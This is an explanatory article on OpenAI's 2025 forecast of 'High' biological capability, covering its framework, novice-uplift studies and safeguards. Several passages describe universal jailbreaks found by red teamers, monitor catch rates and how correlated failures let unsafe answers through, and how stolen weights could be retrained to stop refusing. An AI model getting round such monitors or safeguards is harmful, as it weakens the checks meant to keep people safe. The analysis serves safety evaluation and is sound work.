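# OpenAI's June 2025 warning that its next models would reach "High" biological capability

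## What OpenAI said, and what "High" biological capability means

OpenAI tests its most capable AI models for a few dangerous abilities before releasing them, including the ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. On 18 June 2025, the company announced that it expected coming models to reach the level it calls "High" in this area, which means they could give a person with basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Its models had stayed below that level until then.

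OpenAI made the forecast in a blog post, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which also listed safeguards and announced a biodefense summit for July. The post named no model and gave no date. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, was slightly more specific in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High level. OpenAI had released o3, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), that spring. Despite the word "imminent" in its headline, Axios noted that OpenAI had given no exact timeframe. A month before the warning, Anthropic, a rival developer, had switched on stricter protections for its newest model over similar worries.

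In the post, OpenAI placed o3 and its other current models below the High threshold, though it had already applied early versions of its safeguards to many of them. It admitted that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a bioweapon, and that they cannot definitively predict real-world misuse. It also acknowledged that an attacker would need a laboratory and sensitive materials as well as advice. OpenAI called this physical barrier "not absolute" but did not estimate how much protection it provides, so readers could not tell from the post how much a High model would change the overall risk.

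### The rules behind the word

"High" is a term defined in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, applied at the time of the warning.

The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI leaves smaller harms, such as a poisoning that kills a dozen people, to its other safety measures. (Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.) For OpenAI to track a capability closely, the risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI,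 and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

A rating starts with automated tests. OpenAI sets in advance, for each test, a score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. It considers all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, so test scores alone don't determine its decision.

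This leaves a lot to judgment, and OpenAI has tended to be cautious, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. It first did this in biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A High rating can therefore mean that OpenAI could not show a model was below the threshold, which is weaker evidence than showing that novices succeed with the model's help.

The Safety Advisory Group also judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but it can only advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision on release, and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, predicts that the company will do whatever its leadership wants despite these checks.

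### "High", phrase by phrase

OpenAI classes a model as High in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

"Meaningful" is the loosest of them. OpenAI attaches no number to it, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them, which would describe very different models. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the best clue to what the company has in mind, because it repeats the definition and adds examples. The help should resemble direct contact with a subject expert, be hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and allow successful troubleshooting. The framework lists step-by-step guidance with specific parameters among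 its examples for the tier below, so written instructions alone apparently do not make a model High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, gives the reasoning. The company presumes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the tacit kind that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down.

"Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done without the model, given unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This baseline excludes other companies' chatbots, so a model could rate as High while adding nothing to what a competitor already offered. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the rating of OpenAI's model stays the same, but OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly,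 judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer.

The framework defines a "novice", a term OpenAI puts in quotation marks, as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which includes people who know nothing about a subject. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training. Version 2 omits the example and doesn't define "basic".

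The word "known" limits the High threshold to threats that already exist. OpenAI therefore associates High with an increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state groups using familiar agents. Chemical threats also count, but OpenAI focuses its testing on biology because biological threats could do more damage, and it uses those results to judge the whole category.

### What lies above High

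The next level up is "Critical". A model would reach it if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that US health authorities reserve for pathogens with high mortality and easy transmission. It would also reach it if, when connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it could make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

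For a High model, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development and strong safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. It may then release the model. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, and its rule was to halt further development until it had.

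The permission to release High models drew criticism. Under the 2023 version of the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or below. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the change a large retreat on commitments, but granted that it makes little practical difference because both versions rely on safeguards to reduce the risk. Mowshowitz's main doubt is whether such safeguards can reduce the risk of a model well above the High threshold.

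OpenAI has so far applied the Critical rating only in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, let other work continue, and released the model in September with stronger safeguards. It rated the model High in biology.

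That episode also led OpenAI to start revising its safety rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised an approach that goes beyond its current framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way. The April 2025 biological thresholds still applied when Astra came out.

A further provision commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before making any formal finding. The June 2025 post was a public notice that this work had begun. In August 2026, OpenAI described the post as a step it took while its models "approached the high capability threshold for biology".

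### Three cases

OpenAI's forecast was about models helping a biology graduate recreate a known biological agent, not about models helping an untrained layperson do the same or an expert design a new agent.

The graduate has the basic background and the agent is known, so the remaining question is whether the model gives counterfactual help. The case fits the definition if the graduate would have got stuck in the laboratory and the model's troubleshooting gets the work moving again. It is no evidence of High capability if the graduate could have managed just as well with the search engines and textbooks of 2021, because then the model has given no counterfactual help.

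A layperson doesn't count as a novice under OpenAI's definition, so a model can be High without being of any use to one. A model that could enable someone with no training to make a working weapon could presumably do the same for a graduate, who does count as a novice, so it would be at least High. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework would have rated it Critical, because one criterion for that level was letting "anyone" create a known threat. Version 2 has no such clause, so it would rate the model only High unless the model could also do the work by itself. Mowshowitz judged the new biological thresholds to be stronger and more sensible overall, but they seem weaker for models that help untrained people.

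Helping an expert create a new agent counts as Critical if the agent is highly dangerous. Under the 2023 version, helping an expert develop any new threat counted as High, on the grounds that a weak new agent is an early sign of catastrophic ones to come. OpenAI dropped that clause in version 2, so helping an expert create a new but less dangerous agent is now neither High nor Critical. Helping an expert make a known agent, which the 2023 version rated "medium", doesn't count as High either, however much time it saves.

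### How the press read it

Much of the coverage misdescribed the threat or the person a model might help. In Fortune's *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (2025), Beatrice Nolan wrote that OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier" and that they could enable people with "no scientific background" to create dangerous agents. The highest tier is Critical, which OpenAI did not forecast, and a person with no scientific background is the layperson in the second case. Axios had made a similar mistake when it explained "novice uplift", the added ability a model gives a novice, as help for people without a background in biology. Dataconomy came closer with "minimal scientific background".

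Futurism went further and reported that the coming models might be able to build "brand-new bioweapons". But the same article cites Heidecke as saying that the world had not yet reached the point of creating completely unknown biological threats. He said OpenAI was worried about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with".

OpenAI is partly to blame. It wrote in the body of the post that models might help people "with minimal expertise" recreate biological threats or help "highly skilled actors" create bioweapons. Neither group is what the framework means by a novice, and Futurism quoted only the part about highly skilled actors. OpenAI put the definition of High in a footnote and shortened it, leaving out the word "known" and the comparison with 2021. The post never mentions Critical, so a reporter who relied on it alone could not have learned that there was a higher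 level.

OpenAI's forecast was about what a coming model would be able to help novices do. It could turn out true even if nobody misused the model, and tests and laboratory studies are the way to check it. OpenAI's statement about risk was conditional. Axios reported that the company believed models would soon be capable of novice uplift "without mitigations", and OpenAI pledged in its post not to release a High model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Nolan included this condition in the body of the Fortune article but left it out of the summary at the top, which makes the danger sound like a property of the products people would soon be using.

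OpenAI wrote in its framework that High capability could make attacks with known biological agents more likely and more frequent, but it gave no figure or date and did not predict that attacks would happen. In the post, it wrote that it would not wait for a "bio threat event" before deciding how much protection was enough. A company could hold that policy even if it thought such an event quite unlikely, because a single one could kill so many people.

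## Whether the forecast was right: the evidence that models help novices

OpenAI's forecast came true within a month, by the company's own rating. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, an assistant that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and treated it as High. It is less clear whether such models could help a novice make a weapon. Leading models answer difficult biology questions better than most experts do, and people without training do far better on such questions when they can ask a model. But in the largest published laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the main tasks no more often than novices without it.

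### Four premises

A model meets the definition of High only if four things are true:

1. The model gives accurate and relevant help.
2. The help goes beyond what a novice could find without the model.
3. The novice can turn the help into successful laboratory work.
4. That work produces a usable biological or chemical threat.

Most tests measure only accuracy. Researchers ask a model a set of questions and compare its score with that of human experts. A model that beats experts probably offers something a novice couldn't easily find, but measuring the added value directly requires comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. Researchers can do this with questions on a screen, which costs less, or in a laboratory, which also shows whether people can carry out the model's instructions. Because it would be unethical to test whether novices can produce a weapon,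 laboratory studies use harmless stand-ins. They also tend to leave out the work of obtaining materials and equipment.

### What OpenAI had to go on

Almost all the public evidence in June 2025 concerned how accurately models answered questions. The best-known test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published in April 2025. Virologists wrote its questions, which describe experiments that have gone wrong and are meant to test practical knowledge that people can't look up online. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and none of the false ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The leading model outperformed 94% of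 the experts (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask a colleague, so the test probably understates what a virologist can do in practice. The test is still good evidence that models give accurate help with laboratory problems, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a novice could use that help.

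OpenAI's system cards had described models as "on the cusp" of High earlier in 2025. Models therefore had to improve only slightly for the June forecast to come true, and OpenAI itself would decide whether one had reached High.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology 29 days after the warning, as a precaution. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first OpenAI product to receive that rating. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

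OpenAI acted anyway because small gains add up. Each recent model had been only a little better than the last. If OpenAI had judged each gain separately, it could have dismissed every one as too small to matter while the total passed the threshold. It considered the gains together and concluded that steps of this kind could take a model past the threshold.

The test results do show small gains, and in places none. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, the agent beat the human average of 40% but did no better than earlier models. Even GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI never treated as High, beat that average, so passing it couldn't tell OpenAI much about the threshold. (The 40% comes from an easier version of the questions with a single right answer. OpenAI adopted the all-or-nothing version the following month, with an expert baseline of 22.1%.)

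On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored highest of the OpenAI models compared but below the median expert's 42%. On a third set of questions, on tacit knowledge, the agent and the other models outscored a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, who got 63%. The agent did not reach the 80% that comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

SecureBio's own testing showed a clearer gain. On ten questions from its hardest set, the agent got 4 right, while o3 had averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually failed and that a thorough literature search could answer, so the comparison favoured a model built for web research. The agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions chosen mainly because o3 had failed them. Two SecureBio virologists who spent about ten hours probing the agent found it better than earlier models at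 finding obscure publications and able to handle several parts of a complex request at once.

OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They judged its knowledge and troubleshooting roughly equal to a subject expert's. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because these users already have laboratory experience. They thought less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, partly because the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. These are impressions, with no comparison group, but they cast doubt on whether good advice leads to successful laboratory work. The experts did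 think a resourceful, persistent novice could be a real threat.

### Acting without proof

Five days before OpenAI's warning, Epoch AI, a research institute, published Ho and Berg's review of biological risk testing at eight AI companies. Their main objection was that a good score is hard to interpret. A model that does badly on these tests is probably not much use to an attacker, but one that does well may not be much use either, because the questions leave out much of the real task, including the physical skill that people learn at the bench and the need for a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

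Ho and Berg did not think these omissions proved the sceptics right. They pointed out that virologists don't usually treat bench skill as more important than the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They thought answering the sceptics would probably require physical trials with novices.

Peppin and colleagues were more sceptical in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a paper for the 2025 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. They read the literature as suggesting that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

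Despite such doubts, OpenAI's policy is not to wait for an attack before acting. Unnecessary safeguards would cost a company money and block some legitimate biologists from using its model, but waiting for proof could lead to thousands of deaths if the model does help an attacker. Because the possible harm from waiting is so much greater, it makes sense to act even when the probability of an attack is fairly low.

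Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It designed the ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and use biological weapons, a threshold close to OpenAI's High. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and wrote that it could not clearly rule out the risk. Ho and Berg judged the decision largely justified because the available tests were so inconclusive.

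Anthropic had somewhat more evidence. It reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini reported four. One of Anthropic's ten was a trial of people planning how to acquire a bioweapon with and without the model, but it was also hard to interpret. Anthropic's threshold for serious concern was a fivefold improvement on a baseline of 25%, and Ho and Berg noted that this would mean a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%.

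Precautionary reasoning justifies safeguards but does little to confirm OpenAI's forecast. Comparisons of novices with and without AI are a better test.

### Novices at a screen and at the bench

The best evidence that models help novices comes from Zhang and colleagues, a team mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology hard problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. People with AI gave answers about 4.2 times as accurate as those of people without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had an expert score.

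Most of the participants were programmers with a science or engineering background who typically did one task each, while ten people from fields such as philosophy and English did most of the written questions. The numbers are small, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Still, the effect is large, and it is evidence that the models' help was accurate and more useful than an internet search. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models, even in tasks done on a computer.

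The largest trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less. It began on 26 June 2025, eight days after OpenAI's warning, and ran for eight weeks. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant bench experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants got a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols, and their only training was in safety and a short course on using AI. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

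The main measure was whether participants could complete three core tasks that together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Biosecurity specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

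Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and producing the virus (18% against 12%), but slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the study and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

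The trial is evidence against a large average effect, but not against a modest one. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. No one can say whether a factor of 1.4 would count as "meaningful" help, because OpenAI attaches no number to the word.

The trial also shows some of the reasons novices can fail at an experiment even with a model that can give good answers. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

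The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some procedures, and did not require anyone to join the steps into a complete project. But it was also harder in some ways, since participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study at home. An attacker could take longer and might be more determined than a paid volunteer. The average result also matters less than in most trials, because one unusually capable person could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

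One could object that the trial tested the wrong models. For its first six weeks, the OpenAI models available were o3 and others that the company had rated below High, so a weak effect would be expected. GPT-5, which OpenAI did treat as High, became available only on 7 August. But GPT-5 and o3 were about equal at biology in SecureBio's tests, which weakens this defence of the forecast.

A smaller study gave a more favourable result, but it is weak evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The difference is not statistically significant. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success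 rates are a poor guide to what people could do alone.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had devised improvements that made a DNA cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. That is impressive evidence of the quality of the model's ideas, but the study did not test what novices could do with them.

### Later ratings

OpenAI rated GPT-5's reasoning model High on 7 August 2025, in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show no clear threshold between this model and o3, which OpenAI had rated below High four months earlier. SecureBio measured 41.4% for GPT-5 and 42.0% for o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. GPT-5 also scored lower than o3 on a test about human pathogens, but higher on one of advanced biology and one percentage point higher on OpenAI's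 new troubleshooting test. The change in rating therefore seems to reflect greater caution at OpenAI more than a jump in ability.

The models have improved since. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they exceeded all the expert scores on its knowledge tests, though the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version specialised for biology, had met the High threshold, and it no longer described the rating as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High, and its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) keeps that rating for the two models updated in August.

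OpenAI went back to calling the High rating precautionary for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It used four tests of laboratory knowledge and set a threshold for each based on experts' scores. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculated what the model would score if every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
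|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four results as passes. The tacit knowledge result depends entirely on the adjustment, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows. OpenAI is considering retiring that test and the one on unpublished protocols, because their scores may no longer distinguish between models. The virology result is the clearest sign of progress, since Astra scored well above the threshold even without the adjustment. On the open-ended protocol questions, Astra still scored slightly below the median expert, as ChatGPT agent had.

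All four tests measure the model's knowledge. OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", so it still considered the High rating open to revision more than a year after the warning.

OpenAI had not rated any model Critical in biology when it released Astra. OpenAI tested Astra on four abilities that might help an expert design a new threat, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect what it does, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. These thresholds are less firm than those for High, because three of the tests were new and OpenAI set their thresholds provisionally, based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

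The evidence on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also suggests limits. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading pandemic scientists used an unrestricted version of the model. They tried to draw out ideas for biological threats with minimal prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might, and found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. An outside group, Sequitur Research, tested part of the other Critical ability, which is working without human intervention. The group had the model run weeks of harmless laboratory work in simulation, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be cause for concern.

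## The promised safeguards and the standard of near perfection

Before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could defend releasing its models by arguing that they weren't capable enough in biology to pose a severe risk. Once it treated a model as High, it had to show that its safeguards would stop people from misusing the capability. OpenAI promised five layers of safeguards in the June 2025 post, and a month later it published test results for most of them. The results fall well short of the "near perfection" that Heidecke had called for. OpenAI's case for releasing ChatGPT agent therefore depends heavily on the idea that an attacker would need many dangerous answers over a long period, giving the company time to notice.

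### The five layers

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests. Many requests are harder to judge because they are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves both legitimate science and making weapons. For these, OpenAI wants the model to give high-level answers useful to an expert, but to leave out the step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need.

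If the model answers anyway, automated monitors can block the response before the user sees it. In ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning monitor then checks whether the flagged content is too dangerous to show. OpenAI runs this system on all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools, and its final answers.

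A blocked response also triggers an automated review, and staff look at the case when necessary. They can ban the user, investigate further and, in extreme cases, notify the police. These measures matter most when a dangerous answer has already reached the user, because OpenAI may still be able to stop that person from using it to do harm.

The other two layers, red teaming and security for the model's weights, protect the system as a whole. In red teaming, people try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would, so that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses they find. This is difficult in biology because most skilled red teamers can't tell whether an answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience of getting round a model's safeguards. OpenAI pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who stole them could run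 the model without OpenAI's monitors or bans and retrain it to stop refusing.

The safeguards on o3 and other models in June 2025 were early versions of this whole plan. OpenAI had used its experience with them to improve its technical systems and fix problems in how staff reviewed cases.

The safeguards on ChatGPT agent also cover helping experts make known biological agents. Such help doesn't count towards a High rating, but the specialists OpenAI consulted considered it a serious danger.

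### How close to perfect?

Heidecke told Axios that this was not an area where "99% or even one in 100,000 performance is sufficient". He presumably meant one failure in 100,000 would still be too many. He also said that people must quickly find any harmful use that the automated systems miss and stop it before it causes harm. His standard therefore seems to apply to the whole system, including the staff, so a single dangerous answer would not necessarily violate it.

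The test results for ChatGPT agent allow a rough check of the automated safeguards. OpenAI used difficult prompts written by red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, who were trying to get dangerous information out of the model. The model alone responded safely to 87.9% of the prompts, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not rate High. In separate tests, the topic classifier recognised 96.0% of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content.

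Suppose that someone sends 1,000 of the red teamers' prompts, and that a failure of one safeguard makes a failure of the next no more likely:

1. The model gives an unsafe answer to 121 of the prompts.
2. The topic classifier recognises about 116 of these answers as biology and misses 5.
3. The reasoning monitor blocks about 97 of the 116 and misses 19.
4. About 24 unsafe answers reach the user.

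The failure rate is 0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838), or about 2.4%. A system that was 99% effective would let through 10 of the 1,000, which Heidecke still thought was far too many. One failure in 100,000 would be more than 2,000 times rarer than the 2.4% rate.

Hardly any users send prompts like these, so the 2.4% is an illustration, not an estimate of how often ChatGPT agent gives dangerous answers in practice. On a second set of prompts, which resembled risky requests from real users, the model alone responded safely 96.9% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 0.6%.

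The figures also come from different test sets. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on unusually hard cases, including some that an earlier version had misclassified, so 83.8% may understate its usual performance. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on content that resembled ordinary traffic, where biology is probably easier to recognise than when someone is trying to disguise it, so 96.0% may be too high.

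The weakest assumption is that the failures are independent. A prompt that hides its purpose well enough to get past the model may well get past the monitors for the same reason. If that were always true, the monitors would catch none of the 121 unsafe answers, and 12.1% of the prompts would succeed.

### Why OpenAI counts on time

OpenAI worked with biosecurity specialists to map the steps needed to make and use a biological weapon. It concluded that a single leaked answer would rarely be enough and that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

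This helps OpenAI because an attacker who needs many dangerous answers gives it many chances to spot the account and ban its owner. If a project needed 50 such answers (an invented number) and 2.4% of prompts succeeded, the attacker would have to send about 2,100 prompts. The model would respond safely to more than 1,800 of them, and the monitors would block about 200 answers.

A universal jailbreak, a single reusable way of getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, would change this. An attacker with one that also worked on the monitors might need little more than 50 prompts to get the 50 answers, and might set off few alarms or none. OpenAI therefore made preventing universal jailbreaks the main focus of its work on safeguards. It acknowledged that people might still discover new ones after release, but judged the remaining risk acceptable because they would be hard to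 find, it pays researchers to report them, and it has a team ready to fix them.

In OpenAI's own red teaming campaign, 16 testers sent in 179 submissions. Sixteen of these exceeded its internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. In outside tests, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the agent, all of which OpenAI patched, while the research organisation FAR.AI found three ways to get past some but not all of the defences. It's reassuring that OpenAI fixed the attacks it knew about, but this gives little indication of how many others remained or how hard they would be to find.

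There is also some evidence that OpenAI can catch people who keep trying. It sent two days of red teaming traffic through its normal enforcement process, which flagged every active red teamer for review, and staff banned them all. But red teamers send many suspicious requests in a short time, so they are probably easier to catch than a patient attacker who spreads the work over several accounts.

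Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyses AI companies' safety claims, expected bans to be ineffective for this reason. He thought the weakest assumption in OpenAI's case was that users won't find a way to jailbreak the system persistently. OpenAI says it has measures to stop one person from using multiple accounts, but it published no test of them. Its framework suggests measuring how many accounts a tester can create without detection and how long OpenAI takes to patch a new jailbreak, but the system card for ChatGPT agent includes neither measurement.

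Nikki Teran praised OpenAI's approach on behalf of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. But Teran thought perhaps the most critical open question was how quickly and effectively OpenAI could detect and stop malicious users.

### The cost to legitimate biologists

OpenAI chose to catch as much dangerous content as possible, even if that meant blocking some harmless content. Flagging harmless content lowers the monitors' precision, which is the share of flagged content that belongs in the category they are looking for.

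The topic classifier's precision was 73.7%, so about a quarter of what it flagged as biology was something else. These mistakes matter little, because the classifier only passes content on for a closer look. The reasoning monitor's precision was 64.7%, so about 35% of what it flagged as dangerous was not dangerous under OpenAI's rules, and those mistakes can block a legitimate answer.

The 35% figure comes from a test set full of borderline cases, so it may not hold in everyday use. Ordinary questions are easier to classify, which should reduce mistakes. But dangerous requests are much rarer among real users than in the test, so false alarms could still make up a larger share of what the monitor flags.

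Precision also doesn't measure all of the disruption to legitimate research, because OpenAI's rules restrict some of that research on purpose. The rules classify detailed help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent as high-risk, even if the aim is to develop a vaccine or a drug. Blocking a vaccine researcher's request for such help counts as a success in the test. OpenAI planned to address this by giving vetted institutions a less restricted version.

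A later OpenAI model seems to have had the opposite problem. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model responded correctly to 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%. A model that almost never refuses legitimate biologists may also refuse too few dangerous requests.

### What novices gained from the protected product

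OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices answer questions about making biological weapons. Most public evidence on novices concerns how much models can help them when safeguards don't interfere, while this study addresses how much help someone could get from the product itself.

OpenAI first tested the method with red teamers who had no background in biosafety. It then used contractors with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not in biology. Each person spent at least a day getting used to the agent and took two one-hour quizzes, one about abrin, a plant toxin, and one about anthrax. They could use search engines but no AI model for one quiz, and could use ChatGPT agent for the other. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, and graders gave partial credit.

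| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) |

People with the agent did slightly better on one quiz and slightly worse on the other. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect.

That conclusion seems right, but the study was too small to support much more. OpenAI designed it to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which would put the average person using the agent above about 73% of the people without it. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit. On the abrin quiz, the published margins of error are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15.

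It's also unclear why the agent helped so little. The safeguards may have worked, or the underlying model may not have been much use to these people even without them. OpenAI could have tested which explanation was right by giving another group a version without safeguards, but it reported no such group.

OpenAI also cited the result as evidence that people are unlikely to build up dangerous knowledge by combining harmless-looking answers from several sessions. The study is weak evidence for this because its participants had an hour for each quiz, while OpenAI expects a real attacker to spend weeks or months.

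### Can outsiders check the security?

All these tests apply only when people reach the model through OpenAI's products. OpenAI relies on its security controls to prevent theft of the weights. For a High model, those controls must meet what OpenAI calls the High standard.

Stein-Perlman objected that this standard is so weak and vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. He also found it unclear whether OpenAI claimed this for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote that it had put in place safeguards consistent with a High model, but did not say outright that its security met the High standard.

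The standard does contain some specific requirements that an auditor could check. For example, employees must use multi-factor authentication, and staff must be on call around the clock to respond to security incidents. But OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of attacker the controls should stop, and keeping out a foreign intelligence service would take much stronger security than keeping out a lone criminal. A company could follow every listed practice and still be unable to protect its weights from a capable state.

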